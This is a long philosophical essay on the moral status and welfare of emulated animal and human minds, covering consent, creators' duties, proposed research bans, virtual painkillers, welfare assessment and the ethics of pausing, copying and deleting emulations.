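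But a human-like mind keeps these advantages only as long as nobody edits the mind to remove them. OpenMind could make Emma say that she loves filing tax returns without pay, and she might mean it. Bradley and Saad argue that this would not be real consent, because the company shaped the attitudes behind it. If OpenMind can remove Emma's wish to complain, she may be no better protected than a dog. She may even be worse off, because visitors will believe her when she says she is fine.

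### Whether dependence is bad in itself

Small children depend on others for their survival, and philosophers disagree about whether this dependence is good or bad for them. Chomanski thinks that depending on others this much indefinitely would be bad for an adult. A human emulation could have an adult's abilities and still depend on others this much for as long as it ran.

Someone might object that adults willingly depend on one another, and that love and friendship would be impossible otherwise. Chomanski replies that people choose their friends and don't usually need them to stay alive. Airline passengers trust the pilot with their lives, but they chose to board, whereas an emulation can't agree to its dependence before it exists.

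No child agrees to be born either, which weakens the point about consent. The emulation's position is worse than a child's because children normally grow out of their dependence. If the emulation's makers could arrange for it to do the same, for instance by giving it legal ownership of the hardware it runs on, as Sandberg suggests, much of the objection to creating it would disappear.

Dependence can be bad for an adult for several reasons. The person she depends on may abuse his power. Even if he never does, she may worry that he will, and may try to please him instead of living as she wants. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which Chomanski also discusses, would add that someone at another person's mercy is unfree even if that person is kind.

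Only the first reason clearly applies to a dog. As far as anyone knows, a well-kept dog doesn't worry that its owner will stop feeding it, and it has no life plan that the owner could veto. Dependence seems bad for a dog mainly because of what it allows people to do to it. Some philosophers think keeping pets is wrong even when the owners are kind. Chomanski says that, in a world of perfectly just people, owners who accepted this view would let their simulated animals roam as freely as the hardware and programming allowed.

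Lifelong dependence counts more heavily against creating a human-like mind than against creating an emulated dog. But people can do more to reduce a human-like mind's dependence, because such a mind could take control of its own affairs. An emulated dog will always need a keeper, so its safety depends on who the keeper is.

### The genie and the strays

Chomanski uses imaginary cases to find out when it is acceptable to create such dependence. In the first, a man called Balthasar lives in a world where everyone always does what justice requires. The world has many frozen human embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a high chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device in the child that can change the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child at the press of a button. Only Balthasar will control the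 device.

Chomanski thinks that the genie may make the offer and that Balthasar may accept it. The child will be completely at Balthasar's mercy, but Balthasar will never misuse his power.

The second case is the same except that people are selfish and cruel, and often enjoy hurting others. Here it would be wrong for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. Appointing inspectors wouldn't help, because they would be just as cruel.

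Real people are somewhere in between. Balthasar might not go out of his way to hurt the child, but he might neglect it when its interests clashed with his own, or not know how to help it. Chomanski concludes that the less likely people are to abuse their power over the child, the easier it is to justify creating it. He applies this to emulations by comparing Balthasar to the scientist who makes one and the genie to whoever sets the rules, such as a legislator. He thinks good institutions matter more here than the scientist's own conscience.

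Chomanski's animal case is about stray kittens and puppies with a condition that will kill them before their nervous systems develop enough for anything to feel good or bad to them. A genie can save them only by placing them as pets with willing families. He again thinks that accepting the genie's offer is fine in the just world, wrong in the cruel one and uncertain in the real one.

The cases support his claim that the risk of abuse matters, for dogs as well as people. But they make creation look easier to justify than it is. The puppies already exist and will die if someone turns the genie down, whereas no dog dies if a laboratory decides not to emulate one. Most people want to save a puppy, and this may affect their judgment even though these puppies have never felt anything.

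The families in the story also want pets, whereas a laboratory may want an emulated dog to study chronic pain. Even if the laboratory followed every rule and employed only kind people, preventing abuse would not protect the dog, because the approved experiment requires it to be in pain.

Chomanski assumes that his device never malfunctions and that the genie's child will probably have a decent life. Neither assumption is safe for an early emulation. He recognizes this, and says he is assuming for the sake of argument that researchers can prevent accidental suffering. His conclusion therefore gives a committee one condition for creating a mind, but the committee also needs evidence that the mind would have a decent life if everyone treated it properly.

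Numbers make the condition harder to meet. Balthasar has one child, but a company could sell the same emulation to hundreds of customers. If each of 500 buyers has a 1% chance of being abusive, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is abusive is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx0.993.$$

A laboratory that seems safe enough to keep one emulated dog may therefore have no safe way to sell copies of it.

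### What creators owe

A creator might argue that an emulation has no right to complain, because it would not exist without him. Schwitzgebel and Garza test this argument by imagining a robot with human intelligence and feelings that cost \$1,000 to build and costs \$10 a month to maintain. Its owner decides he would rather spend the \$10 on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the life it has had.

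Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the robot's owner to a couple who have a son and look after him happily for eight years. When he turns nine, the couple decide they would rather buy a boat, and kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. This obviously doesn't excuse them, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think it doesn't excuse the owner either.

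They are less sure about animals. A rancher might say that a steer had a good life and would never have lived if he hadn't planned to sell it for meat. Someone who accepts this might say the same about deleting an emulated dog. But the argument applies only if the animal's life was good overall, so it doesn't excuse a keeper who made the dog miserable.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think creators owe their creations more than they owe strangers. Someone who deliberately creates a mind with human intelligence and feelings has caused it to need support, and has probably chosen many of its features, perhaps including how happy it usually is. They compare the creator to a parent. If the mind lives in a simulated world, they think its keeper is more like a god, because the keeper can cause disasters, raise the dead or undo the past by restoring a saved state. They say people who buy such a mind and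 start it running, or adopt it from an earlier keeper, take on similar duties.

These reasons concern human-like minds, but they also apply to an emulated dog. Its makers also brought it into existence, chose its features and control its world. Their duties may even last longer, because a dog never becomes able to take charge of its own life. Parents gradually let their children do so, and an emulated woman's creators could do the same for her. Anyone who creates an emulated dog should plan to care for it for as long as it runs.

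OpenMind might say that Emma has a good life overall, and that she couldn't have had a life at all without the harms. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would really pay for enough happiness to make up for the harm, since most buyers of meat won't pay extra for animals that had good lives. They also quote Schwitzgebel's remark that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. And making later versions of Emma happy does nothing for the earlier ones whom OpenMind tormented and deleted. This last reply applies equally to animal-like minds, since creating contented emulated mice doesn't compensate the failed versions that came before them.

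### Faulty first versions and the case for a ban

In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind starts Emma's brain with settings averaged from scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one of them. At first her mind is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, it resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million years of processing before she can think clearly. The numbers are fictional, but the order of events is plausible. Her makers can't fix her mistakes without running her, and she may be able to suffer long before she works properly.

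Changing an emulation that already works is risky too. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Carl Shulman's prediction that experiments imitating drugs or brain surgery would leave most emulations impaired or mentally ill. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's warning that some human emulations may have rights but live lives not worth living and be unable to express what they want. A laboratory would find it much easier to put down a mouse emulation in that condition than a human one.

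Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants engineered with mental deficits to make such projects look unthinkable. He imagines a researcher asking for money to create these infants, arguing that science needs to study how they develop. But the researcher wants the deficits, while the makers of an emulation would be trying to avoid them. A closer comparison might be a fertility clinic that expects its experimental method to damage most of the first hundred babies, and hardly any ethics committee would approve that either.

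The comparison is much weaker for animals, because laboratories routinely breed mice with genetic defects to study disease, with approval from committees. Someone who accepts those experiments can't reject an emulated mouse merely because it may turn out to be defective, although it could still matter that nobody would know how badly it was suffering.

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, Metzinger's term for creating conscious experience in machines. The ban would cover research that aims directly at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He wants the ban to be continually revised as evidence comes in, so it could end before 2050 or continue afterwards.

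Metzinger's main fear is the possible scale of the suffering. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary of his argument, explains that he regards the evolution of complex animals as the first explosion of suffering on Earth and fears that artificial minds could cause a second. It adds that these minds might vastly outnumber all the animals and people who have ever lived, and that this might be impossible to reverse. In Metzinger's view, suffering has four prerequisites, so engineers could prevent it by leaving out any one of them. That might work for a machine designed from scratch, but an emulation is supposed to copy the original, and without something that suffering requires, it might no longer behave like the animal its makers wanted to study.

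The ban would need to define clearly what counts as knowingly risking consciousness. In the earlier worked example, a complete mouse emulation had a 38% chance of feeling something, and a fly model with identical cells had less than 1%. A ban on every model with a chance above zero would stop work on both, but a regulator who was certain that software can't feel would ban neither. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects instead that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as he states it. Even if that is right, a better argument for a ban might avoid the error.

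Chomanski opposes a ban because it would give up the benefits emulations might bring and could encourage a black market run by unscrupulous people. The first point has some merit for animals, since emulated mice might spare living ones from experiments. A black market seems unlikely in the early years, when the work needs a large budget and rare skills. It would become a danger once somebody had a finished emulation, because copying a file is easy. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce before anyone completes an emulation.

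The philosopher John Basl has proposed milder measures. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Basl notes that research on animals has oversight designed to protect its subjects, while research on artificial consciousness has none. He thinks researchers without oversight and training are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare. Oversight allows different decisions for different models, so a committee could approve a simulated patch of visual cortex and refuse a whole mouse. But it works only if the committee can recognise a risk, and Metzinger fears that nobody will notice the suffering.

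Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest an Excluded Middle Policy, under which people should consider creating only minds that clearly matter morally or clearly don't. If experts disagree about a mind's moral status, society might enslave or kill beings that matter, or sacrifice real people's interests to protect machines that feel nothing.

For emulations, this policy comes close to Metzinger's ban. It would permit a simulated retina but forbid a complete emulation of a mouse or a human, because experts disagree about whether any software can feel. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that finding a good theory of consciousness is morally urgent, but they give no deadline, and the policy could forbid complete emulations for as long as the dispute lasts.

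The case for waiting is strong for human-like minds, because their makers can foresee that the first versions will be damaged, and almost nobody would accept that risk for a human child. Simple animal models have little chance of feeling anything, so the kind of oversight Basl wants suits them better than a ban, which would stop a lot of useful research. A complete mouse emulation is the hardest case. A committee that would allow a comparable experiment on a living mouse has some reason to allow the emulation, but only if it can limit the number of copies and stop the experiment when something goes wrong.

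### Animals first

Sloat reports that Sandberg expects researchers to start with animals whose nervous systems they understand well, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and then move on to mice. The fictional OpenMind emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it tries a human. Smaller brains are easier to scan, and most people think ruining a mouse's mind matters less than ruining a person's. The work also harms living animals. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg said that simulations can't replace animal tests until they are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require animal tests.

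The risk to each emulated animal may be lower, but researchers will make their most basic mistakes on the first species they emulate, and those animals can't tell them what has gone wrong. An emulated woman could say that her left hand felt as if it were burning. A mouse with the same fault might sit still, and the researchers might conclude that it was resting.

A mouse also can't volunteer. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, argue that the first people researchers copy must be volunteers who can show they understand the risks. They want candidates to live with the research team for as long as the project allows, partly so that anyone with doubts has time to withdraw. They would exclude team members and their relatives, who might feel pressure to agree. They also warn that the volunteer would lose all privacy, as would friends and family who appear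 in the volunteer's memories, so they suggest asking the people closest to the volunteer for consent too.

Feygin and colleagues are less sure what happens if the volunteer later has regrets. People who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project could not take their data back from the public database. A person who asked to withdraw a running emulation would be asking researchers to end another mind's life. Feygin and colleagues mostly imagine a volunteer who is still alive at that point. Today's scanning methods destroy the brain, so the volunteer would be dead before the emulation started, and only the emulation could object.

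Feygin and colleagues also ask whether an emulation has to honour a contract it did not sign. A faithful copy would remember signing it and would wake up with the values that led the volunteer to agree, which is closer to consent than anything a child can give before birth. But the volunteer agreed partly on someone else's behalf, and may have expected to wake up as the emulation and live for ever. If the emulation is a new person, the volunteer took a risk with another person's life for a benefit he would never receive. The safest course is to treat the volunteer's consent as permission to make the copy, then ask the emulation whether it wants to continue. Chomanski notes that if the emulation is the same person, the volunteer can arrange protection for it in advance.

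Even this works only if the emulation can understand the question. Emma couldn't have answered it during her first few million years of processing. Human consent is therefore most valuable once the technology works, but researchers would have to develop it on animals, which can't consent. Rules for medical research on young children, who also can't consent, generally allow only small risks unless the child stands to benefit. The first mouse emulations would probably fail that test. A committee that approves them anyway must be relying on the mouse's lower status or smaller capacity for suffering, and since the mouse hasn't consented, the committee should say which.

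## Meeting the needs of a running mind

A laboratory that runs an emulated mouse has to look after it. The mouse doesn't need physical food or a clean cage, but if the emulation is accurate and can feel, it still gets hungry and can still be cold, bored or in pain. Its keepers have to work out which of a living mouse's needs it still has.

### The Five Domains in software

Welfare scientists assess living animals with the Five Domains model. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1994, when it was meant to grade the harm experiments cause. New Zealand has required its animal ethics committees to use it since 1997. Assessors gather evidence about an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behaviour, and from these they infer the fifth domain, its mental state.

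| Domain | What a simulated mouse can do without | What it may still need |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Calories, water, vitamins | Relief from hunger and thirst, a chance to forage |
| Physical environment | Fresh air, clean bedding | Warmth, somewhere to hide, variety |
| Health | Protection from germs | Repair of faults in the model, relief from pain |
| Behavioural interactions | Protection from real predators | Company, things to do, gentle handling |
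| Mental state | Nothing | More good feelings than bad ones |

Hunger, thirst, breathlessness and pain start with signals from inside the body. Mellor and colleagues describe a loop in which an imbalance in the body triggers a feeling, the feeling drives the animal to act, and the feeling fades once the action corrects the imbalance. A simulation can break this loop. If simulated food doesn't raise a simulated mouse's blood sugar, the mouse could stay hungry however much it eats.

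Leaving out the body could be even worse. A mouse's fat releases leptin, a hormone that lets the brain detect that the body has energy reserves. Mice that can't make leptin eat as if they were starving. An emulated brain with no simulated fat would receive no leptin either, so it might be hungry all the time unless its makers supplied the leptin level of a well-fed mouse. They would also have to set the carbon dioxide level that the brain detects, or an emulated mouse with no lungs might feel that it was suffocating.

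An emulated animal may have unmet needs even if its keeper holds all these values at comfortable levels. Stabled horses on concentrated feed get all the nutrients they need but can't satisfy their drive to graze for hours, which Mellor and colleagues count as a welfare problem. An emulated mouse that never gets hungry might likewise want to forage, so its keepers should scatter some simulated food.

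An emulated brain also needs a world to sense. Gizmodo suggests that virtual worlds like the online game Second Life may be too boring for emulations. A virtual world made for a mouse might also seem rich only to people, because mice see poorly and explore largely with their noses and whiskers, while most graphics software reproduces how things look. A meadow with no smells might seem almost empty to a mouse. Some improvements would be easy. Laboratories usually keep living mice at a little over 20 °C, although mice prefer about 30 °C, and a keeper can warm a simulated cage by changing one number.

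Andregg wrote that Eon was working on a rich environment for its fly, "not just a test box", but he didn't describe what it would contain. Better scenery would make little difference to the fly, which barely uses its vision. Eon could probably do more for it by checking that no input signalling injury or threat stays switched on.

A simulated mouse can't catch an infection unless somebody models one, but it can have faults that no living mouse has. A few badly tuned parameters could cause something like an epileptic seizure. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg thinks that seizure-like activity would suggest the emulation probably wasn't conscious, but that it would be closer to worrying than activity unlike any animal's. A keeper who sees such activity should stop the run and repair the model.

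Company is harder to provide. Mice are social, but adding a second emulated mouse would create another mind to look after. A scripted companion that moved and smelled like a mouse might be enough, and it is hard to see how this deception would wrong the emulated mouse. Mellor and colleagues added contact with people to the Five Domains model of animal welfare in 2020, partly because animals remember what people have done to them. An emulated mouse that can learn will come to fear a simulated hand that appears only to pinch its tail.

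Keepers also need to monitor how fast the simulation runs. The mouse's brain, body and world should all run at the same rate, or its legs will respond too late or too early. If everything runs at a hundred times natural speed, a keeper who checks once an hour leaves the mouse alone for more than four simulated days at a time. A mouse that couldn't reach its simulated water would suffer for most of that time, so keepers should schedule checks according to how much time passes for the mouse.

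Assessors summarise the evidence by grading harms from A (none) to E (very severe) and using a separate scale for good experiences. Mellor and colleagues reject numerical scores because they would imply more precision than anyone can achieve. They also insist on evidence from the animal itself. A running wheel counts as a benefit only if the mouse uses it, and specifying a comfortable cage in the program does not show that the mouse is comfortable.

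### Reading feelings from the inside

The keeper of a living mouse has to judge its feelings mostly from its behavior, but the keeper of a simulated mouse can also record every variable in its brain at every moment. These recordings could reveal distress in a mouse that can't move or squeal, and a program could monitor thousands of mice overnight.

To recognize harm in a simulated mouse, researchers could record the brain activity that accompanies things mice work to avoid, such as heat, and things they work to get, such as sugar. They could train a program to distinguish the two, then test it on something new, such as a loud noise. If the program did well, the keepers could have it halt the simulation whenever the mouse's brain activity resembled the pattern for harm.

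But the program has only learned to recognise avoidance. It might be responding to surprise or to the effort of running away, because both usually accompany harm. Like the tests on the emulated bee, it couldn't show that the mouse feels anything, since the recordings contain only voltages and chemical levels, which don't measure unpleasantness.

If a human emulation can feel, she could help researchers work out what the mouse feels. When she said that something hurt, they could look up what her brain was doing at that moment and search for similar activity in the mouse. This would work best for feelings that mice and people share. Mellor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what feelings go with senses that people lack, such as echolocation. Sandberg told Ars Technica that software might be able to experience something worse than suffering, which nobody would recognise because no living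 creature has experienced it.

Access to the mouse's brain can also mislead its keepers. If they adjust the mouse until the alarm stops, they may have removed its pain, or only the activity that the alarm detects. The best evidence that a mouse is comfortable would therefore be agreement between its brain activity and behaviour that nobody has tampered with, such as eating, nesting and exploring.

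### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg thinks virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones, because researchers could "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain", as he told Ars Technica. They could do this at several points between the injury and the feeling of pain.

The simplest method is to weaken the connections from the neurons that detect injury. For every injury-detecting neuron $j$, the modeller replaces $w_{ij}$, the strength of its connection to neuron $i$, with

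$$w'_{ij}=(1-a)\,w_{ij},$$

where $a=0$ leaves the mouse untreated and $a=1$ blocks the signals completely. This works like a perfect local anaesthetic, and it has no effect on touch if the modeller has picked the right neurons.

Researchers could also simulate a drug such as morphine, provided the model includes the receptors that morphine acts on. They could avoid side effects such as drowsiness by applying the drug only to the circuits that carry pain. A more ambitious method would change the brain so that the mouse still detected the injury but didn't mind it. Some people with brain damage say they feel pain but don't mind it, but nobody knows the circuits well enough to reproduce the effect reliably in a mouse.

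Sandberg also told Live Science that researchers could leave pain systems out of the simulation. This is easy if they are building a model piece by piece, because it won't have pain unless they choose to add it. BioEdge notes that someone could argue adding it would be wrong. But an emulation copies an animal that already has pain systems, so its makers have to remove them, and they may not know everything else those systems do.

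To test whether a virtual painkiller works, researchers could run the simulated mouse from the same snapshot with and without the drug. If it works, the treated mouse should stop guarding the injury and should eat, sleep and explore as an uninjured mouse does. Behaviour alone could mislead them, because a change that paralysed the mouse would also stop it limping and squealing without relieving its pain. They should also check that the parts of the brain that normally respond to injury are no more active than in an uninjured mouse.

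Stopping signals from the injured part is not enough to prevent pain either. Many people who lose an arm or a leg feel pain in the missing limb, although it no longer sends any signals. An injury can also leave the spinal cord oversensitive for weeks. A painkiller that blocks incoming signals may therefore work only if the mouse gets it before the injury.

The drawback of this comparison is that the untreated mouse is in pain. Researchers can reduce this pain by first testing the painkiller on a model of the nerves and spinal cord without a brain, which presumably feels nothing. When they test the whole mouse, they can start with a mild pinch, and for severe injuries they can compare the treated mouse with existing recordings from living mice.

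Even a perfect painkiller can ruin an experiment, and not only a study of pain, because pain also affects sleep, appetite, stress hormones and movement. A mouse that feels no pain may put its full weight on a broken leg, so it would be a poor guide to how broken legs heal. But untreated pain can also distort results. In a study of memory, for instance, the mouse may be too distressed to learn. Researchers who want to withhold the painkiller should therefore have to explain why it would spoil their particular study, and shouldn't be able to refuse it just because the simulated mouse is supposed to be realistic.

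Removing pain also makes it harder to judge what else the mouse feels. The argument from replacing neurons with chips applies to a copy that works exactly as the original did. A simulated mouse without pain systems works differently from a living one, so researchers can't assume that its remaining feelings are the same. It might be calm, or it might feel a new discomfort that they don't know how to detect.

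### The three Rs for virtual animals

Researchers in the United Kingdom who experiment on animals must follow the "three Rs". *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that replacement means preferring methods that don't use animals, reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals, and refinement means causing them less suffering and improving their welfare. Bostrom suggests that similar principles might guide research on some digital minds, but warns that what is right for animals may not be right for software.

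Replacement is puzzling here because the emulated mouse was itself supposed to replace a living one. Sandberg described a perfect emulation as "the ideal lab animal", but if it can suffer, using it instead of a living mouse replaces one victim with another. Developing the emulation will also have used up living animals.

Stevan Harnad, a professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, told the Harvard Political Review that simulated animals could never think or feel. If he is right, the puzzle disappears and every emulated mouse that spares a living one is a clear improvement. A committee that is less certain can compare probabilities. In the earlier worked example, a living mouse had a 95% chance of being sentient and a complete emulation had a 38% chance of feeling anything. Since

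$$\frac{0.95}{0.38}=2.5,$$

replacing one living mouse with one or two emulated mice in the same pain lowers the expected suffering, but replacing it with three raises it.

Laboratories will be tempted to use far more than three. The Harvard Political Review reports that virtual experiments could let scientists study thousands of animals instead of dozens. If a laboratory replaced 24 living mice with 2,400 emulated ones, the expected number in pain would rise from about 23 to 912. The emulated mice would not be a harmless substitute, even though there would still be a 62% chance that none of them suffered.

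The best way to solve the puzzle is to apply replacement again, this time to the emulation itself. Researchers should use the least complete model that can answer their question, because it is the least likely to feel anything. If a model of a spinal cord is enough, they shouldn't emulate a whole mouse.

Committees should measure reduction by the subjective hours that all the copies spend in pain, rather than by the number of animals used. Otherwise, a laboratory could injure one simulated mouse a thousand times and truthfully report that it had used only one. Running more copies of the same mouse also may not improve the science. A thousand runs can show very precisely how a drug affects that mouse, but they can't show whether it works in others.

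Software has its clearest advantage in refinement. Simulated painkillers needn't have side effects, the virtual cage can be as large as the computer allows, and the program can stop a test within milliseconds of reaching a limit. Bostrom argues that people who are unsure whether a digital mind can feel have good reason to take precautions that take little effort or money, as many of these refinements do.

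### A pain study on an emulated mouse

Suppose a laboratory has a complete emulation of one mouse and wants to know whether a new drug relieves chronic nerve pain. The researchers originally plan to test each of ten doses on ten copies, with ten untreated copies for comparison. They damage a nerve in each copy's leg, wait 14 days for chronic pain to develop, and then spend two hours measuring how the copy responds to touch. Each of the 110 copies is in pain for up to 338 hours.

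The committee should first ask whether it would allow this injury in a living mouse. If it wouldn't, it needs a good reason to allow the injury in an emulated one. Even if it would, the researchers can still change the plan. The numbers below are invented, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Choice | Tests on the whole mouse | Hours of pain at most |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 110 | 37,180 |
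| Try all ten doses on the nerves and spinal cord alone, and keep the best two | 30 | 10,140 |
| Let the injury develop once, save a snapshot, and start every test from it | 30 | 396 |
| Run three tests per group instead of ten | 9 | 354 |
| Block pain signals to the brain for the first 13 days | 9 | 42 |

Trying the doses on the nerves and spinal cord first is replacement. It can rule out doses that have no effect on the signals, but it can't show whether the drug makes the mouse feel better.

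The snapshot makes the biggest difference. Researchers with living mice have to injure every animal and wait for each one to develop chronic pain, but only one simulated mouse has to go through the 14 days, because all the tests can start from the same snapshot. Three tests per group should then be enough, since the copies differ only in the drug and any random noise in the model. Running fewer tests saves only 42 hours of pain, because most of the remaining pain comes from the waiting period.

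The last change is the riskiest scientifically. Blocking the pain signals where they leave the spinal cord lets the damaged nerve go on affecting the cord while no pain signals reach the brain. But the brain also sends signals down to the cord, and these may be part of how chronic pain develops. The researchers can compare the simulated mouse's spinal cord, with the block in place, to recordings from living mice that had the same injury. If the two differ in ways that matter, the researchers have to remove the block, and the total goes back to 354 hours.

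Besides the improvements in the table, the mouse should have soft bedding, a nest, and food and water it can reach without using the injured leg. A companion may help too. Any test should stop automatically if the signs of distress go beyond what the committee approved.

At the end, the laboratory will know what the drug does to one mouse. Repeating the study on emulations of four more mice would bring the total to 210 hours of pain, still less than 1% of the original plan, and would make the results much more likely to apply to mice in general.

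### What a human-like mind needs

An emulated woman would need the same basic care as the mouse. She too could be hungry, breathless or in pain if her makers simulated her body incorrectly. But she could tell them what was wrong, and she would have needs that a mouse doesn't have.

To have real contact with other people, she has to run at a suitable speed. If she runs at $s$ times natural speed, a delay of $d$ seconds feels to her like $s\times d$ seconds. At a thousand times natural speed, a friend who takes five seconds to answer keeps her waiting 83 minutes. At a million times, which Ars Technica mentions as a possibility, she would wait 58 days. Running slowly is just as isolating. If she ran at 1/120 of natural speed, she would experience only 55 days before her newborn daughter turned eighteen.

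Gizmodo asks whether human emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can take part in ordinary society. A right to choose their own speed would be even better, since an emulation might want to speed up to finish a book and slow down to have dinner with her family. A laboratory that can't afford to run an emulation in real time has a good reason not to start her yet, unless she will have other emulations to talk to at her own speed.

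She also needs the truth about her situation. She will remember lying down to be scanned, but she may not realise that the scan killed the person whose memories she has. Her keepers might want to wait before telling her, because the news could be terrible. The volunteer can help by deciding before the scan how and when she would like to hear it. But the keepers can't wait long, since she can't agree to anything important until she knows what she is. She should also know who runs her, whether she has copies, and whether anyone has paused or edited her. A scripted friend may be good enough for a mouse, but a woman who had confided in one for years would have good reason to feel betrayed on learning the truth.

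An emulated person's knowledge of her situation affects what she finds worth doing. A former nurse, for example, might enjoy treating simulated patients until she found out that they felt nothing. Her keepers could instead let her advise real nurses or help look after other emulations.

Her body also affects what she needs. McKeown argues in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* that what people owe an artificial mind depends partly on its body, because its body shapes what it can do and therefore what it wants. One of his examples is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who has relationships with hundreds of people at once. The man who loves her can't understand how she could do this and still love him just as much. A human emulation would start out wanting what people with human bodies want. If she later gave up her simulated body and learned to hold fifty conversations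 at a time, she might come to want things her keepers couldn't understand. McKeown warns that people shouldn't treat a preference as absent just because they fail to understand it.

The emulated woman's interests differ most from the mouse's on privacy. A mouse loses nothing when its keepers record its brain, and it may be safer if they do. Similar recordings of the woman could expose her fears, memories and perhaps what she thinks of the people watching her. In 2010, the Gizmodo writer proposed a list of rights for human-like emulations that included a right to conceal their mental states. The woman could still choose some protection, such as a program that alerts a doctor when her pain passes a level she has set and deletes everything else it reads.

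Finally, she needs a say in how her keepers treat her. The same list includes rights to refuse experiments, to see her own source code and to prevent others from changing it against her will. Researchers should therefore ask her before each experiment, accept a refusal, and let her speak privately with someone outside the laboratory. They should ask again as her circumstances change, because agreeing to one test doesn't commit her to the next.

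A human emulation too badly damaged to talk can't do any of this. Its keepers would have to look after it much as they would the mouse, judging from its behaviour and brain activity whether it was hungry, frightened or in pain. They might also have some idea of what the volunteer would have wanted, and if the emulation recovered enough to understand them, they should ask it.

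## Pausing, copying and deleting

When a pain study on living mice ends, researchers usually kill the mice. The study in the earlier example would end with nine copies of one emulated mouse, each with a damaged nerve. The laboratory could stop all nine between two steps of the program, so that none felt anything, and it would still have the snapshot from which every test began. It isn't obvious whether this would be nine deaths, one death or none.

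### Partial death

When a biological animal dies, its experiences stop and its memories and habits disappear, all at once and irreversibly. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations, by contrast, can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad".

Pausing a simulation stops the mind's experience but doesn't otherwise change it. If a keeper stops the program after step 5,000 and resumes it a year later with the same input, step 5,001 is exactly what it would have been without the pause, so the simulated mouse can't notice the gap. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes a similar interruption in people, an operation in which surgeons cool the patient's brain to 10 °C and stop the blood flow for about an hour. All communication between neurons stops, and the patient meets most of the legal requirements for death until the surgeons warm the brain again.

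Going back to a snapshot loses more. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. With a ten-year-old backup she would have lost far more, and with one from when she was five, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death for such a robot would be a matter of degree.

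An emulated mouse that restarts from last week's snapshot loses a week of learning. If the mouse was in pain that week, the pain still happened, even though the restarted mouse doesn't remember it.

All this assumes that the mind that restarts is the same mind that stopped, or nearly the same. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, holds that people have reason to care about their own future because the same brain matter will go on producing their consciousness. If McMahan's body were destroyed and a perfect replica created at the same moment, he would have no reason to look forward to the replica's life as his own. On this view, a volunteer who expects to wake up as an emulation is mistaken.

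The view is harder to apply to a mind that is already software. Computers routinely move running programs between processors, and it would be odd if each move killed an emulated person. Bostrom and Shulman think a move between computers can give an emulation everything it has reason to want from survival, and that the move need not be objectionable if the emulation consents. Philosophers may never settle whether an emulation survives such a move, so its keepers should let it decide whether to take the risk.

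### Why death is bad

The most widely accepted explanation of why death is bad for someone is that it deprives them of good life they would otherwise have had (the deprivation account). Deleting an emulated mouse that would have had another pleasant year deprives it of that year. If the mouse had only chronic pain ahead of it, deletion is good for it.

A biological mouse dies of old age within a few years, but an emulated one needn't age, so how long it lives depends on how long its keeper runs it. It makes more sense to compare deletion with the life the keeper could reasonably have given the mouse than with the life he planned to give it. Otherwise, a keeper who planned to switch the mouse off tomorrow could use that plan to excuse deleting it today, by claiming that it loses only a day.

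Another explanation is that death frustrates people's plans. *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (McMahan, 1992) discusses Bernard Williams's view that some desires give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel is one, because she has to stay alive to do it, while wanting a toothache to stop is not, because dying would also stop it. An emulated woman has many desires like the one to finish a novel. A mouse may have none, in which case deleting it painlessly does it no harm by this account. But a mouse halfway through building a nest might have something like a project, even if it can't imagine next week. Williams also saw some merit in the deprivation account, so frustrated plans may be only part of what makes death bad.

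McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, starts from a problem with the deprivation account, which holds that death is worse the more good life it takes away. This implies that the worst time to die is just after beginning to exist, so on some views the death of a newly fertilised egg is worse than the death of a twenty-year-old. McMahan finds this hard to believe. He thinks the badness of death also depends on the strength of the psychological connections, including memories, intentions and lasting traits, between the individual who dies and the later self who would have enjoyed the lost years. Most animals live mostly in the present, so their connections are weak.

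One simple way to write this is

$$L=\sum_k c_k\,g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the good in the $k$th lost year and $c_k$ is the strength of the connection to that year, from 0 to 1. Setting every $c_k$ to 1 gives the deprivation account. Suppose a mouse and a woman would each have run for ten more good years, and a good year for the mouse contains 0.4 times as much welfare as one for the woman. On the deprivation account, the mouse loses 4 and the woman loses 10. If the average connection is 0.05 for the mouse and 0.8 for the woman (again, invented numbers), the losses become 0.2 and 8. Her death was 2.5 times as bad as the mouse's and is now 40 times as bad.

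An emulation can be both new and mature, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. A woman whose keepers delete her one second after first starting her has existed no longer than a newly fertilised egg, but she already has decades of memories and plans. On the time-relative account she loses almost as much as any adult would, so her having only just begun to exist doesn't excuse her keepers.

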